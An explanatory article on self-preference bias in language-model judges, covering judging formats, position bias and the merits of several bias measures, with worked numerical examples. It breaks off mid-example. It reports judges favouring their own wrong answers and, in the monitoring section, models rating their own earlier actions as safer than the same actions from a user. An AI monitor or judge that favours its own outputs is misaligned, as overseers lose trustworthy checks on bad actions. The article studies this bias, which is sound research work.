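# Self-preference in language models used as judges, and how rewording answers shifts their verdicts

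## What an LLM judge does and what counts as self-preference

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt to score an answer or pick the best of several. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because an open-ended request, such as one for a travel post about Hawaii, has no answer key that a simple program could use to check answers.

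A judging model sometimes has to assess its own answers, and self-preference is its tendency to favour them more than their quality warrants. Researchers have looked for it in the chatbots of 2023 and the commercial models of 2026, but they still disagree about how much of the effect they measure is favouritism and how much is misjudgement. Some test this by changing an answer's style but not its content and checking whether the verdict changes.

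The case for using LLM judges rests largely on their agreement with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Such an average can hide a problem if the errors are concentrated in comparisons that include the judge's own answers.

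### Three judging formats

In the simplest format, the judge reads a question and one answer and gives the answer a numerical score. The MT-Bench prompt for this format instructs the judge to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. This format needs only one call per answer, but the judge can miss small differences between two good answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected these ratings to shift more than head-to-head verdicts when the judge model changes.

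In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers under neutral labels, and returns the label of the answer it judges better, or a tie if the prompt allows one. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and eight models make 28 pairs for every question. Either format can also include a reference solution. On ten maths questions, each asked in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt. When the prompt also contained a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

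A judge that ranks a list sees all the candidates at once. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising clinicians. Each model then judged all eight unnamed answers to each question, including its own, in random order. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them without ties. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

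LLM judges also rank their own outputs in studies that are not about bias. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o and four medical professionals ranked anonymised outputs from three models, one of which was GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from those of the human reviewers.

### From a verdict to a probability

A pairwise prompt can be very short. This one follows the pattern that Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used for questions about long reading passages:

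> Passage: …
> Question: …
> Answer 1: …
> Answer 2: …
> Which of the two answers is correct? Reply with "1" or "2" only.

Nothing in it tells the judge who wrote what. Any favour toward its own answer has to come from the text.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Since the whole verdict here is a single token, a tester can read off how strongly the judge leaned as well as which way. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the probabilities of the labels A and B into a score for answer A:

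score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest going to a tie or to stray tokens, the score for A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Wataoka and colleagues let the judge write an explanation first and took the probabilities at the point where the verdict letter appears. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) told the judge to output only the letter. Some companies do not release these probabilities, and for their models Chen, Wang and colleagues assigned 1 to the letter the judge printed and 0 to the other.

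Ratings can be treated the same way. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 5, then averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.3 to "5", the score is 4.1, whereas using only the most likely token would give 4.

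The weighted average adds less detail when the judge reasons before it answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning often concentrates the probability on one score, so the weighted average and the most likely token are nearly the same. A test of rewording may therefore miss effects too small to flip the verdict.

### Asking twice

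Many judges show position bias, which means they favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, most often the one that comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. Only GPT-4 gave consistent results more than 60% of the time. Position bias can easily be mistaken for self-preference, for example when a tester always puts the judge's own answer first and the judge tends to favour the first answer.

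The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Researchers combine the two replies in different ways, and the choice matters. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 when that answer comes first and 0.3 when it comes second.

- Wataoka and colleagues, like Panickssery and colleagues, average the two. The result is 0.6, which leans toward the judge's own answer.
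- Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if it wins in both orders, so the pair becomes a tie.
- Mahbub and Feng call the judge ambiguous on this pair and drop it from the analysis.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also let the judge declare ties. If the judge picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, its pick stands. If it picks a different answer in each order, the result is a tie. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that dropping inconsistent pairs gives each judge a slightly different test, because judges are inconsistent on different pairs.

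A list of eight answers has 40,320 possible orders, too many to try. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the list for every judgment, estimated how much each position shifted an answer's rank, and subtracted that shift.

### Where a biased judge does damage

LLM judges are most visibly used in benchmarks, where a judge compares many models' answers to produce a ranking, so a biased judge puts models in the wrong order. *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a benchmark described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. Compared with human preference, it ranked OpenAI's GPT models slightly higher and Anthropic's Claude models lower. This bias toward a developer's whole line of models is broader than a judge favouring its own answers.

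In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward signal, and developers adjust a model to produce more of what the judge scores highly. The judge's bias then changes the model as well as misreporting its quality. Wataoka and colleagues warn that a judge can pass on its own style and policies in this way, and a model that has absorbed them will then score well with that judge.

Monitoring, in which a model checks actions, is the use with the most direct safety stakes because a lenient monitor lets bad actions through. The model might judge whether to approve a change to a program or whether an email leaks confidential documents. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a bias closely related to self-preference in this setting. They found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier turn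 than when a user presents the same action for review. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect. Their experiments change where the same action appears in the conversation, whereas tests of self-preference compare how a judge treats its own text with how it treats someone else's.

### Harmful and harmless votes

Researchers define self-preference differently. Mahbub and Feng, like Chen, Wei and colleagues, apply the term to any vote for the judge's own answer. Panickssery and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a judge that scores its own text higher than others' even though human annotators consider the texts equal in quality. Only the narrower sense identifies a fault, because a strong model that keeps voting for itself against weak competitors may be right.

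Questions with an answer key make the difference easy to see. Take only the pairs in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. Every verdict then falls into one of four cells:

| | Judge votes for its own answer | Judge votes for the competitor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answer right, competitor's wrong** | Harmless: the answer deserved to win | Error against itself |
| **Own answer wrong, competitor's right** | Harmful self-preference | Correct verdict |

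Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call the harmful votes illegitimate self-preference and the harmless ones legitimate. The table excludes pairs with two right or two wrong answers, because the key gives no basis for choosing between them. For tasks without a key, such as summaries or advice, human raters or a panel of other models supply the reference verdict on which answer is better, so the table's accuracy depends on their judgment.

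A judge can look excellent in the top row and poor in the bottom row. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 500 maths problems. When it chose its own answer in such pairs, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the judge's own answer is right 960 times and wrong 40 times. If the judge votes for itself in 940 of the pairs where it is right and 34 of those where it is wrong, nearly 97% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it misses 85% of its own errors. That may be good enough for an overall ranking, but not for a task that relies on the judge to catch its own mistakes.

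Even a vote in the harmful cell, where the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, does not prove favouritism. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell which answer is right, and might have chosen the wrong one whoever wrote it.

"Self" here means that the same model writes the answer and judges it, under different prompts. The judge has no memory of writing the answer, and Mahbub and Feng point out that the model does not behave in exactly the same way in the two roles. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only in an empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

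### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them, because they consist of wording to which the model gives a high probability. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, so "She spread butter on the toast" has a lower perplexity than "She spread butter on the ledger". A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of one fiftieth.

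A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model because it generates them from tokens it assigns high probability. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human ones and found that most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, the effect was about as strong whether or not the judge had written the answer. Such a judge would also favour another writer's text that read like its own, so familiarity is a plausible alternative to authorship as an explanation for self-preference.

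### What a tester has to find out

The MT-Bench paper used an early term for a judge favouring its own answers, "self-enhancement bias", which Zheng and colleagues borrowed from social psychology. They compared the win rates that six models received from LLM judges with those they received from people. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Anthropic's Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges that favoured themselves also favoured some other models, and the data were few, so Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias existed. They noted that a better test would be difficult because it is hard to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

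The 2023 comparison left three questions for later work, the first of which is whether the judge is biased at all. A high win rate for the judge's own answers is not enough to show bias. A tester also needs an independent estimate of how often those answers deserved to win.

We can test whether the bias depends on authorship by comparing how often the judge votes for its own answer with how often it votes for an equally good or bad answer from another model. If the rates are the same, the judge is making mistakes but not favouring itself.

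According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for judges, a robust judge should give a paraphrase the same score as the original. If the score changes, the judge may have been responding to style, or the rewording may have damaged the answer. A tester who rewords only the judge's own answers and doesn't check how other judges react to the same edits cannot tell which of these happened.

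## Choosing a measure of self-preference

All but the crudest measures of self-preference compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with an estimate of the verdicts those answers deserved. The estimate can come from an answer key, human raters or other models. The choice of measure matters because a judge can look heavily biased on one and fair on another.

### The win rate and what it leaves out

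The raw own-answer win rate is the share of all comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer. It can be calculated from the verdicts alone, but by itself it provides almost no evidence about bias, because it depends heavily on the competitor. Chen, Wei and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B compare its solutions to 500 maths problems with those of seven other models. It chose its own solution 86% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small model, and 16% of the time against GPT-4o. Ties also distort the rate because they count as comparisons that the judge's answer did not win, so a judge that often declares a tie gets a low rate whether or not it is biased.

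With an answer key, a tester can subtract the wins that the judge's answers deserved. Roytburg and colleagues write this as

Bias = SP − Acc

where SP is the average probability with which the judge votes for its own answer, and Acc is the share of pairs in which that answer really is the better one. Mahbub and Feng provide an example in DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight Chinese model. By its own verdicts it won 73% of its comparisons with the other models in their reading test, but by the answer key it won only 66%. Its bias is therefore 7 percentage points. The weaker models in the test erred in the opposite direction. They often preferred another model's reasoning even when their own answer was correct, and so gave themselves too few wins.

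Those 7 points are a net figure. A judge can give itself wins it did not earn, which raises its self-estimate, and it can overlook wins it did earn, which lowers it. Roytburg and colleagues separate the two:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × harmful rate − Acc × (1 − legitimate rate)

The harmful rate covers the pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, and gives the share of them in which the judge votes for itself anyway. The legitimate rate gives the same share for the pairs in which its own answer is better. Here are two invented judges whose totals both match the figures for DeepSeek-V3:

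| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Legitimate rate | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Harmful rate | 0.50 | 0.303 |
| Unearned wins | 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.170 | 0.34 × 0.303 = 0.103 |
| Overlooked wins | 0.66 × 0.15 = 0.099 | 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.033 |
| Self-estimate | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Bias | 0.071 | 0.070 |

Judge P misses half of its own mistakes, while Judge Q misses fewer than a third and also recognises more of its own good answers. Judge Q is clearly the better judge, yet their net biases are within a tenth of a point of each other. If Judge P's legitimate rate fell to 0.742, its overlooked wins would cancel its unearned ones and its net bias would be zero, even though it would still vote for half of its own wrong answers.

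For this reason a tester with an answer key should report both rates as well as the difference.

### The harmful rate on tasks with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues built their study around the harmful rate, which they call harmful self-preference propensity:

harmful rate = votes for the judge's own wrong answer / pairs in which its own answer is wrong and the competitor's is right

The eleven judges came from three model families, Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. All faced the same seven competitors, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B up to GPT-4o, so differences between judges could not come from some having easier opponents. The tasks were the 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and programming exercises checked by running the code.

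Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code. But on maths and MMLU, the better models also had higher rates of harmful self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer in 30% of the relevant maths pairs and 48% of the MMLU pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of the maths pairs and 73% of the MMLU pairs. The pattern was weak on code, where the rates were 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-72B.

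The same study also uses a "legitimate self-preference ratio", which is the share of a judge's votes for itself that were correct. This ratio is easy to confuse with the legitimate rate in the formula above. Judge P has a legitimate rate of 85%, but only 77% of its votes for itself are correct (0.561 out of 0.731). Readers comparing figures from two papers need to check the denominator of each figure.

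A high harmful rate can also rest on very few cases. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is a plain average of seven rates, one for each competitor. Five of the seven are 100%, and the other two, against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, are 53% and 50%. Weak competitors seldom solve a problem that a strong judge has missed, so their rates come from a handful of pairs, but each counts as much in the average as the rate against GPT-4o. Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting its votes, and got 54% for this judge from 20 examples. With 20 yes-or-no verdicts, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 22 points. Better judges make fewer mistakes to test them on, so getting a firm figure for a strong model requires harder questions.

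The measure excludes pairs in which both answers are right, so a judge could favour its own style among correct solutions without changing its harmful rate. It also does not distinguish favouritism from an inability to recognise the error, which is why Roytburg and colleagues add a comparison with outcome-matched answers from other models.

### A gold judge in place of the key

Most requests that people make of a chatbot have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues obtained the reference verdict from a "gold judge", a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) that wrote none of the answers under test. Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the biased judge and the gold one:

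DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judge gives the same answers

The test data were 500 examples from each of three sources: AlpacaEval, which contains everyday instructions; TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; and a set of German–English translations. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. For the same pairs, the Llama model gave the Qwen answers 50.0%, and the gold judge gave them 54.5%. The DBG score, which compares Qwen's verdict with the gold judge's, is therefore −2.2 points, so Qwen if anything slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing its verdict only with Llama's would have suggested that it overrated them.

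Both measures depend on the panel used as the gold judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked it against human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The panel gave the large model a win rate of 66% and the humans gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. The DBG score is less sensitive to these disagreements because it uses only the average, where errors in opposite directions cancel. They affect a harmful rate computed from the same labels more, since one wrong label moves a pair from the deserved wins to the undeserved ones.

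The score also has trouble comparing judges of different strength. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus a bonus b if the judge wrote it. If δ is the quality gap between the two answers, the judge votes for its own with probability

σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An unbiased judge would vote for it with probability σ(δ), and the DBG score is the average difference between the two probabilities. The curve σ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same bonus can produce very different scores. Suppose a strong and a weak model judge each other's answers, with a quality gap of 3, and each gives its own answers a bonus of 2. The strong model raises its own win rate from 95% to 99%, a DBG score of 4 points. The weak model raises its own from 5% to 27%, a score of 22 points. They are equally biased, but the strong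 model scores lower because its win rate was already close to 100%.

This complicates one of the study's main findings, that larger models favour themselves less. When Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B judged each other's answers, the 70B model had a DBG score of 0.4 points and the 8B model had a score of 21.6. The smaller model may well be more biased, but part of the gap could come from the ceiling.

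Guessing also inflates the DBG score. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points when paired with Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B version scored 2.1. A judge that guessed at random would give itself half of the wins, so if its answers deserved only 8% of them, it would score 42 points without any favouritism. There is good reason to suspect that the 0.5B model was guessing. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the test on the released answers, its average probability of voting for its own inferior answer was 49.8%.

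These properties help to explain why two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that self-preference shrinks as models grow, while Chen, Wei and colleagues report that harmful self-preference grows. Their tasks differ, but the difference in measures alone could produce the disagreement. For example, suppose a strong judge's answers are better in 95% of pairs, and it has a legitimate rate of 0.97 and a harmful rate of 0.86. Its net bias is only about 1.5 points, because its answer is rarely the worse one. A weak judge whose answers are better in 30% of pairs, with a legitimate rate of 0.70 and a harmful rate of 0.45, has a net bias of 22.5 points. The strong judge therefore has a much lower net bias than the weak judge, even though its harmful rate is nearly twice as high.

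### Pairs of near-equal quality

Self-preference can also be measured without deciding which answer deserved to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of roughly equal quality, where an unbiased judge would not favor its own.

Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored each of the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, on five qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The scoring cost $78, and Yang and colleagues estimate human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

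Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = own rate − baseline rate

The own rate is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. For the baseline, the judge compares equal answers by two other models, one of which the tester marks beforehand as the target. The baseline rate is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the target's answer in both orders.

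Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of +0.31. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. Yang and colleagues also tested every model on 100 easier pairs, in which the answers' scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Seven of the twenty models chose the better answer less than 80% of the time, and some did hardly better than chance, so their self-preference figures mean little.

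The two scoring models used to identify "equal" pairs differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates "equal" from "unequal". Averaging their scores removes some of this noise. Three human experts, who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, agreed with the automatic labels on 80% of pairs, and Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases for them. Random errors mostly make the result less precise, but a consistent error would be worse. If the two scoring models overrated Claude's answers, many of the "equal" pairs would contain a slightly inferior Claude answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be right to vote against itself. The main conclusions held when Yang and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 0.75, but changing the threshold would not remove a consistent error.

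The baseline does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. By their definition, every pair of third-party answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, and the judge can pick only one of the two in both orders. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It can never exceed 50%, and it does not depend on what the judge likes. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answers 100% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its measured self-preference would be +0.5, although authorship plays no part in its verdicts.

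The baseline does remove the effect of inconsistent verdicts. Llama-3.2-3B almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so it picked its own answer both times in only 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Without the baseline, that low rate would look like a strong aversion to its own work.

### Eight judges and 620 clinical questions

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which eight models ranked one another's answers to clinicians' questions, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. If one judge ranks an answer higher than seven others rank the very same text, the difference can't come from the text's quality. The study uses three measures:

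- Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer.
- Answer Score Bias = score from the judge that wrote the answer − average score from the seven outside judges.
- Own-Answer Win Rate = share of competing answers that the judge ranks below its own.

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive Answer Rank Bias means the judge places its own answer closer to the top than the other judges do. Scores run from 0 to 5. The Own-Answer Win Rate uses no outside judge and, like any raw win rate, does not separate the quality of the judge's answers from its preference for them.

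The table gives the results for all eight judges. The two columns of average ranks follow from the win rate and the rank bias. For example, a judge with a 99.4% win rate against seven competitors ranks itself 1.04 on average.

| Judge | Own rank for its answers | Outside judges' rank | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
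| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Which model shows the most self-preference depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, having ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the outside judges also ranked its answers best, and its rank bias of +0.97 is only the fourth largest. Qwen 3.8 27B won just 18.8% of its own comparisons, which suggests little self-preference, yet it placed its weak answers 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did.

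In the oddest case, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra was probably a strict marker that was even stricter with the other models' answers. Ranks account for differences in strictness between judges, which raw scores do not, because every judge has to distribute the same eight places. Ansari and colleagues chose Answer Rank Bias as their main measure for this reason.

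However, a judge's rank bias is limited by how highly the outside judges rank its answers, because it can't rank itself above first. They placed the answers of Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0, so its bias could not exceed about 1.0, and it reached 96% of that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's limit was about 3.7, and it reached 80% of it. The order of the judges in the table therefore depends partly on how good their answers were, and Claude Opus 5's lower score does not mean that it is only a third as biased as Sol.

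On 100 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues also removed the five scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average rank bias was +1.26, almost the same as the +1.22 with the criteria. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured themselves, and the effect for Qwen 3.8 27B was too small to distinguish from zero. So the criteria neither caused nor restrained the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise found that self-preference persists when a program can verify every item on the scoring list. With scoring lists, the bias was about as large as with direct scores and much smaller than in pairwise comparisons, so a tester should not compare figures across formats.

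On another 200 questions, the judges saw the name of the model behind every answer, and the average rank bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. Hiding the names evidently does very little to reduce the bias, because the judges are responding to something in the text of the answers.

In a separate test, each model played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias was +0.57, +0.53, +0.62 and +0.61, about half as large as for single questions and with no clear trend. The win rate was especially misleading here. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first among the eight models' after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias stayed positive at every length, so the fall in win rate did not mean that the model had lost its self-preference.

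Each model answered each question once, and each judge ranked each list once per condition, so the study can't show how much the figures would vary on a second run. It also doesn't yet include a doctor's opinion to compare with the rankings, because Ansari and colleagues haven't completed their planned blinded review by physicians.

### Is departing from the other judges always bias?

Without the physicians, Answer Rank Bias measures a judge's disagreement with seven other language models. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, which is some reason to read the bias as favouritism. If their opinions differed only at random, some would have ranked their own answers lower.

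But a judge might apply the same standard when it writes and when it judges. Suppose a developer trains a model to favor short clinical answers that name their sources. The model will write such answers and rank them highly whoever wrote them. Its rank bias will be positive, but if doctors favor the same kind of answer, it will be the best judge on the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at 4.7. If physicians also ranked them near 4.7, Sol would be a badly biased judge, whereas a physician ranking near 1.7 would mean that the other judges were biased.

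Evidence from an earlier group of models casts doubt on the GPT judge, and almost as much on the panel. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the same 620 questions, with answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool whose platform supplied the questions. Physicians compared the answers in pairs without knowing their source. They rated GPT-5.5 lowest on all five criteria, but GPT-5.5 as a judge strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Here the physicians' ratings provide a human standard, and the judge's departure from it looks like bias.

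The same physicians' rankings can also be used to test the panel. Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the physicians' ranking was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude, 0.47 for Gemini, and −0.07 for the three models combined. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but differed substantially on the order of the rest. These correlations are rough, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four systems changes tau by about 0.33, and physicians who saw the same pair agreed with one another only 74% to 77% of the time. Still, a panel that matches the physicians' ranking this poorly is a weak basis for calling a dissenting judge wrong.

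Adding more judges doesn't help if they all share a bias. Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreliable Judges*, compared six language models with 71 human experts. The models gave longer answers higher scores, but the humans did not. Long answers kept their high scores even after the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining judges, checking their agreement and reversing the order of answers reduce the variation between judges but not any bias they share. In the panel of Ansari and colleagues, too, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. A judge that didn't favor length would rank short answers higher than such a panel does, and if it also wrote short answers, the difference would count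 as self-preference.

Answer Rank Bias is therefore best treated as a warning. A large value shows that replacing the judge would change the rank of the judge's own model, which anyone running a benchmark needs to know. To establish bias in the strict sense, a preference beyond what quality warrants, the tester needs an answer key or judgments from qualified people for at least a sample of the questions.

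### Which measure suits which data

The choice of measure usually depends on the available data. Where human votes exist, they can replace the gold judge, as in Wataoka and colleagues' metric. A study of whole model families can use a fully crossed panel like the one in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

| What the tester has | Suitable measure | What it controls for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
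| Only the judge's verdicts | Own-Answer Win Rate | Nothing | Depends on how strong the competitors are |
| An answer key | Net bias, reported with the harmful and legitimate rates | Which answer is correct | Strong judges make few errors to test; inability can look like favouritism |
| No key, but human raters or neutral models to compare the answers | DBG score | Average quality of the answers | Little room for strong models to show bias; random guessing inflates it for weak ones |
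| Answers from many models and neutral models to score them | Self-preference on pairs of near-equal quality | Quality gaps and order-dependent verdicts | Does not remove a taste for style; errors in the scores make unequal pairs look equal |
| Several judges that rank the same list | Answer Rank Bias | Quality of each answer | Measures departure from the panel; limited room for top-ranked answers |
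| Several judges that score the same answers | Answer Score Bias, on standardised scores | Quality of each answer | Raw scores confuse strictness with self-criticism |

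## Separating favouritism from mistakes on hard questions

The harmful rate counts only questions the judge itself answered wrongly, so a high rate can reflect ordinary mistakes as well as favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues tell the two apart by showing the judge other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

### Why a judge struggles with questions it got wrong

Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who can't work out the answer unaided will often also pick the wrong option, and may guess or rely on superficial cues.

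A team unconnected with the 2025 study of harmful self-preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned the same idea into a simple model. It assumes that a judge without an answer key works out its own solution and approves any answer that agrees with it. Let c be the probability that the judge's solution is right, and let ρ be the probability that, when an answer is wrong, the judge's solution contains the same mistake. The probability that the judge rates a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

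½ × (1 + c − ρ)

If c and ρ are both 0.3, the result is 0.5, no better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet came close to that in practice. On research-level maths questions with five options, it solved 27%, little more than the 20% expected from guessing, and as a judge it rated right answers above wrong ones 49% of the time. On factual questions, it solved 57% and rated right answers above wrong ones 74% of the time.

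The value of ρ is probably highest when the judge wrote the wrong answer itself, since a model that attempts a problem twice will often make the same mistake both times. Such a judge would approve its own answer because it agrees with the conclusion, and would approve the same conclusion from any other source.

A model that can solve a question may still misjudge answers to it. *S2J* (2025) reports that models picked the better of two answers about 95% of the time when the prompt contained the correct solution, but misjudged between 15% and 35% of the problems they could solve themselves.

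### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

Roytburg and colleagues call their control the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They apply it to the harmful rate because, in their breakdown of bias, that is the only source of unearned wins. The test has six steps:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer lost to the competitor's, according to the reference verdict.
2. For each question, find outcome-matched answers, meaning answers from other models that also lost to this competitor's answer.
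3. Ask the judge to compare its own answer with the competitor's, in both orders, and average the probability of a vote for its own.
4. Replace the judge's own answer with an outcome-matched one and ask again. If a question has several outcome-matched answers, use the average over all of them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.
6. Average the differences over all questions and run a paired t-test to see whether the average is above zero.

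For a question x, the difference is

Δ(x) = s(own answer, competitor's answer) − s(outcome-matched answer, competitor's answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer in the brackets. The test statistic for N questions is

t = mean of Δ / √(variance of Δ / N)

Both comparisons use the same question and the same answer from the competitor, so a question that is hard for the judge should be hard both times. The average of Δ is the judge's surplus, the extra support it gives to a wrong answer when that answer is its own.

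Here is an invented judge with five failed questions:

| Question | Vote for own answer | Vote for outcome-matched answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.57 | +0.10 |

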